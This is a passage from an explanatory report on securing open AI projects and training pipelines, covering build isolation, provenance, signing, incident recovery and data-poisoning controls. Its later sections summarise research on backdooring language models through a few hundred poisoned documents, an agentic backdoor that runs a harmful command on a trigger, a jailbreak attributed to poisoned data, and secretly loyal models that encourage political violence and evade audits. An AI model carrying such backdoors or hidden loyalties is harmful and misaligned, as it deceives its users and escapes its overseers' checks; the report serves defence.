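The build runs on a fresh machine that exists only for that job. Tests, security scans and publishing run as separate jobs, and only the publishing job can obtain publishing credentials. A compromised scanner could still report false results, but it could not steal those credentials. This isolation does not help if the source code is already malicious, or if someone has pointed the build at a different repository.

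The publishing job needs permission to upload the finished package to PyPI. Under an arrangement called trusted publishing, the project stores no PyPI password or permanent token. Instead, GitHub gives the job a signed statement of which repository and workflow (a file of instructions for an automated job) it belongs to. PyPI compares the statement with what the maintainers registered in advance, then issues a token that lasts 15 minutes. This establishes which workflow made the upload. It would also have left no PyPI token for the March attackers to find in the scanning job, so the Mozilla.ai guide's claim that trusted publishing eliminates the attack vector entirely is fair for that attack. But an attacker who controls the workflow, as in October, still receives a valid token.

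### What the finished package can prove

The pipeline also signs Batchfeed 3.2. The signature offers little protection if the project keeps its signing key where an attacker can copy it. LiteLLM replaced its stored key two days after the October attack, and in November it moved to keyless signing, which leaves no permanent key to steal. The signing service checks the workflow's identity, issues a certificate that expires within minutes, and records the signature in a public log. The laboratory still has to check that the signature comes from Batchfeed's workflow, not just that one exists.

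Vulnerability scans do not replace checking who built an image. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* explains that a scanner would have found nothing to flag in the malicious Trivy image, because scanners look for known flaws and do not verify the builder.

A provenance record contains more than a signature does. For Batchfeed 3.2 it would list the hash of the package, the repository and commit that the build started from, the workflow, and the service that ran it. SLSA, the standard whose source levels cover review, has a separate set of levels for builds:

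- Level 1: a record exists, but the project could have written anything in it.
- Level 2: a hosted build service creates the record and signs it.
- Level 3: the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key where the build's own steps cannot reach it.

At level 3, a Batchfeed maintainer would have to break into the build service to forge a record. A record is useful only if somebody checks it against what they expected, though. In October, a complete record would have listed a source repository with an extra hyphen in its name, which a person could easily miss but an automated check would catch. But SLSA does not require records to list every input, and LiteLLM's release system fetched its source from a separate repository, so a less complete record could have looked normal.

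Reproducible builds, which Malka proposed as a way to catch the xz backdoor, let the laboratory check a package without relying on the build service. The laboratory builds Batchfeed on its own machine from the same commit, with the same pinned tools and instructions, and checks that the result matches the published package byte for byte. If it does, the package came from that source, even if an attacker controls the project's pipeline. The March packages would have failed this test because the code on GitHub was clean. The October package would also have failed, provided that whoever rebuilt it started from the real repository.

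Maintainers need patience to make builds reproducible. Builds often differ because a tool has written the date into a file or packed files in a different order, and code compiled for graphics processors can vary with the compiler. Maintainers can usually fix these causes one by one, but this approach rarely works for a trained model. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. During training, thousands of processors finish their work in a slightly different order each time, and the small differences grow over the run. A laboratory can therefore prove that its training library matches the source, but it usually can't prove the same for a trained model.

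The table compares how the defences would have worked in the two LiteLLM attacks if the project had fully implemented them and users had checked the results.

| Defence | What it establishes | March attack | October attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions and hashes | The file is the one somebody chose earlier | Strong, for the pipeline and for users | Strong for users |
| Hardware-backed login | Somebody held the device at login | Little: the attackers had tokens | Little, unless every release needs a touch and the owner cannot waive it |
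| Isolated builds | One step cannot read another's secrets | Strong if the scan was the route | Little: the attacker changed the source |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | A particular workflow made the upload | Strong: no stored token to steal | None |
| Signing | Who released the file, and that it is unchanged | Strong: the uploads had no valid signature | None: the signature was valid |
| Provenance | Which source and workflow produced the file | Strong: the uploads had no valid record | Strong only if the record lists the source |
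| Reproducible build | The file matches the source | Strong | Strong |

### Valid records on malicious packages

Provenance shows how something was made but not whether its maker was honest. If Jia Tan had committed the backdoor script to the xz repository and released it through a level 3 pipeline, the provenance record would have been entirely accurate.

In August 2026, a malicious release of the JavaScript package @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen carried valid npm provenance. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes how the release stole cloud credentials on installation and published copies of itself on npm, PyPI and a Ruby package registry. Malware that spreads this way can obtain valid provenance records from each pipeline it takes over. A rule that automatically accepts any package with provenance would have accepted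 this release.

A registry can also rely on the wrong identifier when deciding which repository to trust. In *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, Adebayo (2026) describes a flaw found by Bloom Security, a company that sells protection against such attacks. npm's version of trusted publishing identified a GitHub repository by its name instead of its permanent ID number. If someone renamed or deleted their account, an attacker could claim the old name and create a new repository at the same address, without stealing any credentials. Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages with over 10 million downloads between them. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it. Rules for checking provenance should also use the permanent ID.

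PolinRider, a campaign that researchers link to North Korea, undermines the source history that provenance records refer to. It had reached more than 7,600 GitHub repositories by November 2026, according to The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026). Some victims were programmers who ran a fake take-home test for a job. The malware steals a developer's GitHub tokens, which the attackers use to alter the repositories the developer can write to.

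They do this partly by rewriting a project's Git history. With a force-push, a user with enough access can replace existing commits with altered ones, which can keep the original author, date and description. The malware then appears in the history as part of an old, familiar change. The altered commit has a different hash, so anyone who had pinned the original would notice, but a provenance record made afterwards would correctly name the altered commit as the source. In 375 repositories, the attackers hid a loader (a small program that fetches the rest of the malware) in a minor utility package or in conftest.py, a file that a popular Python testing tool runs automatically. A build pipeline that tests such a project would therefore run the malware before any release. A project can block force-pushes on its main branch with one setting, but an attacker who has stolen an owner's token can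 switch it off.

### What to set up first

A small open AI project can do the following in order, and the first three steps should take its maintainers a few days at most.

1. Move publishing to short-lived credentials, then delete every old publishing token. An old token that nobody uses is as dangerous as one in daily use.
2. Give a hardware security key to everyone who can publish. Keep the organisation's owner account for administration only, and never put its tokens on a server.
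3. Run tests and scanners in jobs that have no secrets, pin everything that the release job uses, and block force-pushes.
4. Require a second maintainer to approve each release with a touch of their own key, and do not relax the rule during a busy week.
5. Publish signatures and provenance, which a hosted build service can produce with a few lines of configuration.
6. Make the build reproducible when someone has time, and ask a user of the library to rebuild each release.

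A project with only one maintainer can't carry out step 4. It can instead notify a mailing list when it builds a release and wait a day before publishing it, which at least gives somebody a chance to object.

A large laboratory has more machines to protect and can afford stronger measures. It should start by setting up an internal mirror (its own store of approved packages) and blocking all other downloads on machines that build or run training code. It can hold new versions in the mirror for a week before anyone installs them. The same rule has to apply to AI agents. Adebayo reports Bloom's finding that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on some developers' machines, far more than anyone will inspect by hand. Researchers will dislike the delay, so the laboratory needs staff who can approve an urgent package within an hour or two.

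Second, the laboratory should list every credential that can change training code, reward code or stored checkpoints, and replace the permanent ones with credentials that expire when a job ends. It can then configure the training cluster to reject any job whose code lacks provenance from the expected repository and workflow. Independent rebuilding takes the most work, so the laboratory should begin with the libraries closest to the model, such as data loaders, and use two build systems with different administrators. It should also ask suppliers of training data for evidence of the same basic controls, and give each supplier access only to its own projects.

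### What to revoke and rebuild after a compromise

The Trivy and LiteLLM teams both knew about an exposure before the attackers fully exploited it. The Trivy team replaced its credentials too gradually, and the LiteLLM team left one key active for four and a half months. Recovery therefore depends on a complete list of credentials, which a team should write before an incident.

1. Stop all publishing and any training job that uses the affected systems. Copy the logs somewhere that the attacker cannot reach, since the October attacker deleted records within minutes.
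2. From a clean computer, revoke every credential that the affected machines could read, all at once, before issuing any replacements. Docker gives the same advice. The list includes login sessions, SSH keys (which give remote access to servers), cloud and database passwords, signing keys and the tokens of AI agents. LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account that it knew to be safe.
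3. Have a second person try each old credential and confirm that it no longer works.
4. Wipe the affected machines and rebuild them from trusted copies. Installing a clean version over the bad one is not enough. PyTorchKR warns users of LiteLLM 1.107.0 to delete the malicious files before they reinstall.
5. Compare earlier releases with their source. After the March attack, LiteLLM did this for every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and published the hashes.
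6. Warn users through a channel that does not depend on the compromised accounts, because an attacker who holds those accounts can close the warning.

An AI developer should also suspect any checkpoint or processed dataset that an affected machine could have written to since the earliest possible date of entry, not just since the first visible damage. For LiteLLM in October, those dates were 11 days apart. The developer should go back to the last checkpoint whose hash it recorded elsewhere before the entry date, and repeat the training from there with clean code. Tests of a suspect checkpoint are unlikely to find a well-hidden backdoor, but managers will be tempted to rely on them and carry on, because a restart at a large laboratory could discard more than a week of work on thousands of processors. A laboratory should therefore decide in advance who can order a restart, and record checkpoint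 hashes often enough to limit the work lost.

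## Controlling who and what can change the training data

An AI developer can secure its code and credentials and still train a compromised model if someone has tampered with the training data. People contribute data much as they contribute code, but the data usually gets less vetting. A patch to an open-source project has a named author, a description and a reviewer, while a web page enters a training set along with billions of others, often without anyone at the company reading it.

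### Who contributes training data

| Contributor | Main stage | What they can do | Closest equivalent in open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web authors, including people who comment on other people's pages | Pre-training | Publish or edit text that the company later collects | A stranger whose patches a program merges automatically |
| Maintainers of public datasets | Any | Change the files or links that developers download | The maintainer of a dependency |
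| Labelling and expert contractors | Post-training | Write example answers and grade the model's answers | A new contributor whom a sponsor vouches for |
| Staff who assemble post-training sets | Post-training | Choose, edit and weight the examples | A maintainer with commit rights |
| Users whose feedback the company reuses | Post-training | Reward bad answers | Accounts that press for a change, as "Kumar" and "Ens" did |
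| Models that generate data | Any | Pass on their own faults in the text they write | An AI agent that opens pull requests |

Some attacks on web data exploit the time between someone checking a page and a developer downloading it. Several public image datasets are only lists of links, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from that domain. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself at known times, so a vandal who edits a page just before it is copied can get the edit into the copy, even if editors soon correct the page. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examined both methods. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency with US and foreign partners, puts the cost of buying domains at as little as $60 for one dataset. It also cites an estimate that attackers could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia.

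Comment sections give strangers another way in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. They inserted text into saved copies of web pages, not live sites, and ran the copies through the filters of a published dataset. The chance of success for a random page was

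0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first number is the share of pages with comments, the second is the share of comments that remain after a program extracts the page's text, and the third is the share of those that pass the filters. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Automated accounts could do this, but many sites moderate comments or require a login, and the estimate assumes that every comment section is open to the attacker.

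Post-training data also comes partly from public sources. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that popular community datasets of worked reasoning are downloaded tens of thousands of times a month. A developer who uses one relies on its maintainer as much as they would rely on the maintainer of a software library.

Contractors write much of the rest. Recruiters now offer lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). About 30,000 professionals a week work through Mercor, the supplier affected by the March attack on LiteLLM. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes how Mercor hired one of them, a writer using the name Katya. An AI interviewed her on camera, and some weeks later she signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. Managers never told her whose model she was training.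 After that project ended abruptly, Mercor offered her another, with an introductory session 45 minutes after she signed.

That is more checking than Jia Tan faced, but much less than Debian requires. Hiding the client's name makes it harder for a contractor to target a particular company, but it also prevents an honest contractor from judging whether an odd instruction makes sense. A contractor who stays long enough may still reach several companies, since Mercor's clients reportedly include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*).

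### How few documents a backdoor needs

Earlier studies of poisoned pre-training data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. Larger models train on more data, so this would make them harder to attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination three times.

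The backdoor they tested makes a model produce gibberish when it sees a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. With 100 poisoned documents it did not work. With 250 it worked at every size. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data, that is

- 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% for the model with 600 million parameters
- 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% for the model with 13 billion

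The largest model saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the same 250 poisoned documents still worked. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. If 250 documents were also enough for the largest K2 model, which was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, about one token in 36 million would be poisoned. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment did not go beyond 13 billion parameters.

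Gibberish is a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether 250 documents could teach a model to write insecure code or favour a sponsor. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

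Their fine-tuning experiments come closer to real harm. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar attack on a set of 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse. Poisoning 2% of those 4,500, or 90 examples, made the backdoor work more than 90% of the time. A later stage of clean training disabled the backdoor, so a company should check the data for the final stage most carefully.

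### Whether a harmful backdoor survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied the question that Souly and colleagues left open. They trained small agents, with up to 4 billion parameters, to carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pre-training data, to make the agent run a harmful command when it encountered a trigger. The backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, one type of trigger usually worked in the largest model, while another worked much less often.

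The researchers also tried the weaker trigger with 2,500 poisoned documents, a 200th of the original amount. The share of test prompts on which it worked fell from a fifth to about one in 70, even though the agent got 32 attempts at each prompt. This harmful backdoor barely functioned with ten times as many documents as the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed, so their figure can't be assumed to hold for every backdoor an attacker might want. But one in 70 is not negligible for an agent with many users, and nobody has established how few documents a better-designed backdoor would need.

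How this changes with model size is also unclear. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted grew stronger from their smallest model to their largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted a preference for one company over a rival, as with Airbus and Boeing. Clean instruction training left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters and under 15% in one with 709 million. A trigger that leads to one fixed command may be harder to overwrite than a general preference. All of these models are far smaller than the ones companies sell.

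### The DeepSeek R1 incident

Banerjee and Aarne's main example of poisoning outside the laboratory is DeepSeek R1, but the evidence is weak. Pliny the Liberator keeps a public GitHub repository of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In January 2025, R1 dropped its restrictions after a prompt told it to look up Pliny's work and do the same, even without an internet connection. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) concluded that R1 had learned the behaviour from the repository, and called it a real case of data poisoning.

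They did not inspect any training data or compare R1 with a model that had never been trained on the repository. The repository may well have been in R1's training data, since developers collect a lot of public code. However, R1 was easy to jailbreak even without planted text, as Dyos (2025) reported in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*. R1 could also have learned about Pliny from ordinary posts and articles, and responded accordingly.

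At about the same time, Pliny got a similar result from Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That model found Pliny's text through live web search. A security researcher told The Stack that he would class this as prompt injection, where a model follows instructions in something it reads while working, although the same text could poison a later model trained on it.

Anyone could test the claim about R1 by repeating the prompt with an invented jailbreaker's name. If the invented name works equally well, the repository probably made little difference. DeepSeek could also search its training data, which would be quick if it kept a record of its sources. For now, poisoning is a plausible but unproven explanation of the incident. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also says attackers are already poisoning training data, but its guidance does not name a case.

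### What filters can do

If a filter removes a share c of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 of them in the training set has to get 250 / (1 − c) into the data the company collects.

| Poisoned documents removed | Documents the attacker must plant |
|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

Banerjee and Aarne do a similar calculation and correctly stress that even the largest of these amounts would be a tiny fraction of a 100-trillion-token training set. But the number of documents also matters to an attacker, because 250,000 are much harder to publish unnoticed than 250. More seriously, the calculation assumes that documents pass the filter by chance. Someone who knows how the filter works can write 250 documents that all pass, and so needs no more than the number in the top row. Stricter filters also discard more good text. One that wrongly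 removed 1% of K2's pre-training data would lose about 151 billion tokens.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) found that filters can miss poisoned post-training data even when the defenders know exactly how the attacker made it. A company therefore also needs to control who can add data, and to keep records that let it trace bad data afterwards.

### Seven controls for training data

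Open-source projects already have a version of each control in this table.

| Control | Open-source counterpart | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each dataset | The maintainer of one part of the Linux kernel | Data whose origin or purpose nobody can explain | A dishonest owner |
| Fingerprints taken at collection and checked at training | Pinned hashes for dependencies | A stored file that someone edited or swapped | Text that was already bad when the company collected it |
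| An append-only log of every addition and filter change | A Git history that nobody can force-push over | A filter that someone quietly loosened | Any harm done before somebody reads the log |
| A second approver for post-training sets | Two-person review | An engineer who adds examples alone | Examples that look harmless |
| A limit on each contributor's share | GitHub's limit on a user's open pull requests | One contractor who supplies all the poison | A large group of sock puppets |
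| Spot checks | The re-review of the University of Minnesota's patches | Visible poison in a small dataset | A few documents among hundreds of millions |
| Filter authors who do not supply data | Authors who cannot approve their own patches | A supplier who writes data to fit the filter | A filter author and a supplier who collude |

The owner decides what enters a dataset and records where each part came from. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises companies to first quarantine outside data on isolated machines and test it before moving it to internal systems. For synthetic data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each example. A model's output can pass its traits to another model trained on it, particularly if both were built from the same base. This can happen even when the text seems unrelated to those traits, so a reader may not notice anything wrong.

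The company computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each file on arrival, and the training program computes it again when it reads the file. The NSA guidance says to abort the training run and audit the whole database if the two hashes differ. People who publish lists of links can include a hash of the content at each link, so that developers can reject anything a new owner has substituted after the domain expired. A crawl of the open web has no trusted original to compare with. The Australian guidance adds that a matching checksum or signature does not show that the source was clean, and the same was true of the signatures on Tan's xz releases.

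In an append-only log, each entry can include the hash of the entry before it. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to change every later one. The company should regularly copy the newest hash to a system that the log's administrators cannot edit. Otherwise, the administrators could rewrite the entire log. The NSA guidance also recommends that whoever makes a revision sign it. Entries should cover changes to filters and to the proportions of each source, because either can alter what a model learns even if no document changes. If the company later discovers a bad source, the log shows which models were trained on it.

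The second approver should see what has changed since the last approved version, the reason for the change, and a sample of the new examples. Banerjee and Aarne would require several people to approve changes to any dataset. For pre-training data, the approver cannot read the documents and can only judge the source and the filter settings, so reviewing changes in this much detail is practical mainly for post-training data.

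A limit on how much each person can contribute works best as a number of examples. A percentage limit would let each person supply more as the dataset grows, while the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor like the one in Souly and colleagues' experiments stays about the same. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that for some other kinds of poison the share matters more than the count, so a company could set both limits and apply the lower.

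If 980 contractors write a post-training set of 24,500 examples and each may contribute at most 25, an attacker who needs 90 poisoned examples must control at least four accounts. If the attacker uses only four, almost everything from those accounts will be bad, and someone who reads two examples from every contractor will almost certainly see some of it. The attacker could instead hide one bad example in each of 90 accounts, but would then have to get 90 people, real or invented, past the supplier's identity checks. A company can set similar limits for websites and for users whose ratings it reuses. The NSA guidance describes a similar measure for web data, which is to trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites.

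Random spot checks also work well on a set of this size. If a checker reads 500 of the 24,500 examples, the chance of reading at least one of the 90 poisoned ones is

1 − (1 − 90/24,500)^500 ≈ 84%

A checker who recognises only half of the poisoned examples still has about a 60% chance of catching one. Manual checks are much less effective for pre-training data. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model in Souly and colleagues' experiment trained on about 260 million of them. Someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. It is more useful to plant known bad samples in that data, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest, and check that the filters remove them.

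An attacker who knows how the filters work could write 250 documents that all pass. Contractors and data vendors should therefore not learn how the filters work, and an engineer who writes a filter should not also choose the data that goes through it. Banerjee and Aarne go further, proposing to split the filters among several teams so that no single team understands all of them. They acknowledge that this slows the work and leaves a few senior people with unusual power. A fully open project can hold one filter back until training ends and then publish it with the rest.

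Some of the official advice is less useful to a model developer. The NSA guidance recommends that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data avoid it for now. That is reasonable for the government agencies and infrastructure operators it mainly addresses, but a company that trains large language models can hardly do without web data. The guidance also suggests adding more clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' results, published five months later, suggest that this would do little against the backdoors they tested.

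### Testing whether the controls work

Much of the case for keeping complete records rests on what more capable models might do. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note from a research organisation, is mainly concerned with future models that do AI research themselves. A secretly loyal model of that kind could pass its loyalty on to its successors. The note describes three levels of protection:

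- Plan A: the company stops anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audits each trained model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data.
- Plan B: the company does the first two but keeps no such record.
- Plan C: the company only audits its models.

Forethought suspects that the leading companies are currently at Plan C. It expects Plan B to prove inadequate in the end, but would still give it about 55% of new research effort, against 40% for Plan A, because companies may not have built the records in time if very capable AI arrives within a few years. This split makes sense for researchers, who can work on either plan. A company choosing what to build has more reason to start on the records now, because it cannot reconstruct them for a model it has already trained.

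In the proposed research, a red team tries to poison a model and a blue team tries to detect or remove the poison. The blue team starts with the best current methods and keeps them fixed while the red team gains new abilities, such as adding more data, testing its poison against the filters or looking inside the half-trained model. Once the red team succeeds, the blue team improves its methods. If that is not enough, it gets extra security measures, such as keeping the details of its filters secret. A company would learn from this which measures are worth their cost.

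A company can test these controls on a small scale without training a model, under the same conditions as a test of code review with planted flaws. One employee could try to slip 90 harmless, specially marked examples into a post-training set. The company would see whether the approver, the contributor limits or the spot checks caught them first, and would remove any remaining examples before training began.

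## Signing and checking open-weight releases

A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it overnight if it discovers poisoned training data. Once the company has published the weights, it cannot replace the copies on other people's disks. When PyPI blocks a malicious release, as it did with LiteLLM's, new installations from PyPI stop and users can move to a clean version. But someone who has downloaded a model may run it offline for years without contacting the publisher again.

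Released weights are also harder to check than released software. Nobody can read them the way they can read source code, and outsiders can rarely rebuild them exactly. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that testers can rebuild over 96% of Debian packages byte for byte. Large language models are nowhere near that level of reproducibility.

People also train released models further on their own examples, merge them with others or compress them, and then publish the results for others to build on. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to models at least two such steps from the original. A backdoor in the original may survive in its descendants, but their files have different hashes, so a list of bad files will not identify them.

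### Signing a model and catching a swapped file

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works much like software signing, but one signature covers a whole collection of files:

1. The publisher's program computes the hash of every file, including the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
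2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest, either with a stored key or through a service that verifies the publisher's identity, such as a company email account.
4. If the publisher uses the identity service, the service records the signature in a public log.
5. The downloader checks the signature and the signer's identity, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

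Signing each file separately would let an attacker combine genuine weights from one release with a genuine tokenizer from another. Signing one manifest for the whole release prevents this. At one gigabyte a second, hashing a 131-gigabyte release to check it takes only a little over two minutes.

Suppose a laboratory publishes a model called Heron, and an attacker breaks into a download site and replaces one of the model's weight files. The downloader's program would get the following results (the hashes are invented and shortened).

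| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the download | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 41d0…9c | 41d0…9c | Match |
| tokenizer.json | b7e2…05 | b7e2…05 | Match |
| weights-1.safetensors | 0f93…e8 | 0f93…e8 | Match |
| weights-2.safetensors | c85a…17 | 62be…d4 | Mismatch: reject the release |

The attacker could change the manifest to list 62be…d4, but the laboratory's signature would fail. If the attacker signed the new manifest, the signature would be valid but would carry the wrong identity, so the downloader has to tell the program whose signature to expect. The attacker could also delete the signature and hope that nobody requires one. Another option is to offer an old version of Heron with a known flaw and a genuine signature, so the downloader needs to check the laboratory's own website for the current version.

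Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the check on a small IBM model. After someone deletes the model's settings file, verification fails with the message "Signature mismatch".

An attacker can avoid the check by using a lookalike name. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the company Mithril Security altered an open model, GPT-J, to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon. It uploaded the model under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real publisher, EleutherAI. Google (2023) wrote that with signatures, such a model would either fail verification or lead back to the attacker. That is too optimistic about attribution, because a signature from a throwaway account doesn't identify the person behind it.

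### Three maturity levels, and how far publishers have got

Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, divides model signing into three maturity levels:

- Level 1, basic artifact integrity: the publisher signs the finished files, so a downloader can check who released them and whether anyone has changed them since.
- Level 2, signature chaining and lineage: each release also refers to the signed models and other components it came from. If a base model turns out to be bad, people can trace the models built on it.
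- Level 3, structured attestations: the publisher signs detailed statements about how it trained and tested the model. A company's software can read these and refuse any model that breaks its rules.

Adoption is mostly at level 1. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that automatically signs each upload with the uploader's account identity. This saves publishers work, but anyone who takes over an account can get valid signatures too. The page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still listed the standard's own signing tool as an early "alpha" version in October 2025.

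Many users run compressed copies of a model, often made by a third party, instead of the files that the original developer signed. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded collections of GGUF files, a common format for running models on ordinary computers. None recorded enough about the compression for an outsider to repeat it exactly, although in 148 cases the necessary weights and calibration data were available. A third party can sign its compressed copy, but the signature does not show that the copy came from the developer's weights.

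The difficulty of reproducing compressed model files looks fixable. Using only the published descriptions of four collections, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the files in one popular compressed format. After they added a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact compression recipe for each part, seven of eight files matched byte for byte on one type of processor. A compiler setting also made the tested machines produce matching results, and it worsened the model's prediction score by only 0.06%. Publishers could release compressed copies with these details and invite others to reproduce them.

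### Attaching a training history

Google proposed in 2023 to extend SLSA, the standard for software build records, to models. Much of this work is still at the design stage. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a post on the signing project's GitHub page, ralphbean suggests expressing signatures, SLSA records and lists of components in one common format.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal, a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer the model gives. Each record contains the hash of the one before it. For the training data, the developer hashes every document, then combines the hashes in pairs until a single hash remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. To prove that a document was among 15 million, the developer need only reveal about 24 other hashes, because 2^24 is about 16.8 million.

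Such a proof shows that a document is on the list, but not that the developer trained on nothing else. An insider who slips 90 extra examples into the final stage can leave them off the list. Sharif would also reject compressed copies with unusually large errors, but Liu and Tsai found that a small, targeted edit can evade that kind of check. The proposal is one person's draft, and no standards body has adopted it.

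Records are useful only if somebody acts on them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate that checks an outside model's records before a company uses it, then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. The gate would also refuse file formats that can run hidden code when loaded, which a valid signature does not prevent. Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how well the gate works, and they acknowledge that it would not reliably catch a subtle backdoor.

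### Valid signatures on corrupted models

Jia Tan's signatures on the backdoored xz releases were valid, and a compromised model can also have a valid signature. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signatures can't reveal changes made during that period. Signing at the end of training also can't reveal whether someone poisoned the training data.

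*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, warns that researchers can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models that evade black-box audits, which examine a model's answers without looking inside it.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes an experiment in which researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open Chinese model, to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the model encouraged acts such as political violence. The 60,237 training conversations included counterexamples in which the model refused, to teach it to be selective. In tests, all three models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

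The researchers then tried five auditing techniques, including asking the model directly and writing the start of its answer for it. None revealed the loyalty unless the auditor knew which politician the model favoured. Knowing what kind of conversation triggered the loyalty was not enough. When the auditor knew the name, the most successful technique worked in 17% of 30 attempts on one model. An automated auditor that knew both the name and the trigger got loyal-looking answers from the smallest model in 40% of conversations, compared with 70% from the same model before the loyalty training. An auditor without a clean model for comparison could easily flag the wrong model as loyal.

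The tested models were fairly small and had one crude loyalty. The audits may also have failed partly because this loyalty appeared less reliably outside the researchers' own test conversations. A more careful attacker could make it more reliable. Auditors could also be more thorough by examining the model's internals, which the researchers did not try. Anyone can try this with an open-weight release, which is an advantage over models that companies keep on their own servers.

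The ICML paper also mentions a commercial model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. This was Grok 4, which users caught in July 2025 looking up Elon Musk's opinions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. The case shows that a model can favour someone without an attacker planning it, but it is weak evidence about concealment because users noticed the behaviour quickly.

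Auditors have one advantage over people searching for ordinary backdoors. A trigger can be almost any text, but *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that only a limited number of governments, companies and powerful people are plausible beneficiaries. Testing 100 of them in 20 kinds of situation, with 20 conversations each, would take

100 × 20 × 20 = 40,000 conversations

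and as many again with a clean model for comparison. A large laboratory could afford this, but it would still have to guess the right situations.

The ICML paper's research agenda has five directions:

- Build test models with known loyalties, from narrow ones to broad ones in which the model chooses its own moments and methods.
- Try existing detection and removal methods on those models.
- Find out which ways of planting a loyalty actually work.
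- Protect the monitoring systems, since an attacker could corrupt those too.
- Develop ways to detect and remove a loyalty after training, even without knowing its trigger.

The second and fifth would help publishers most. Attackers could also learn from the first and third, so researchers should publish detection results more freely than training recipes.

### What more access gives an auditor

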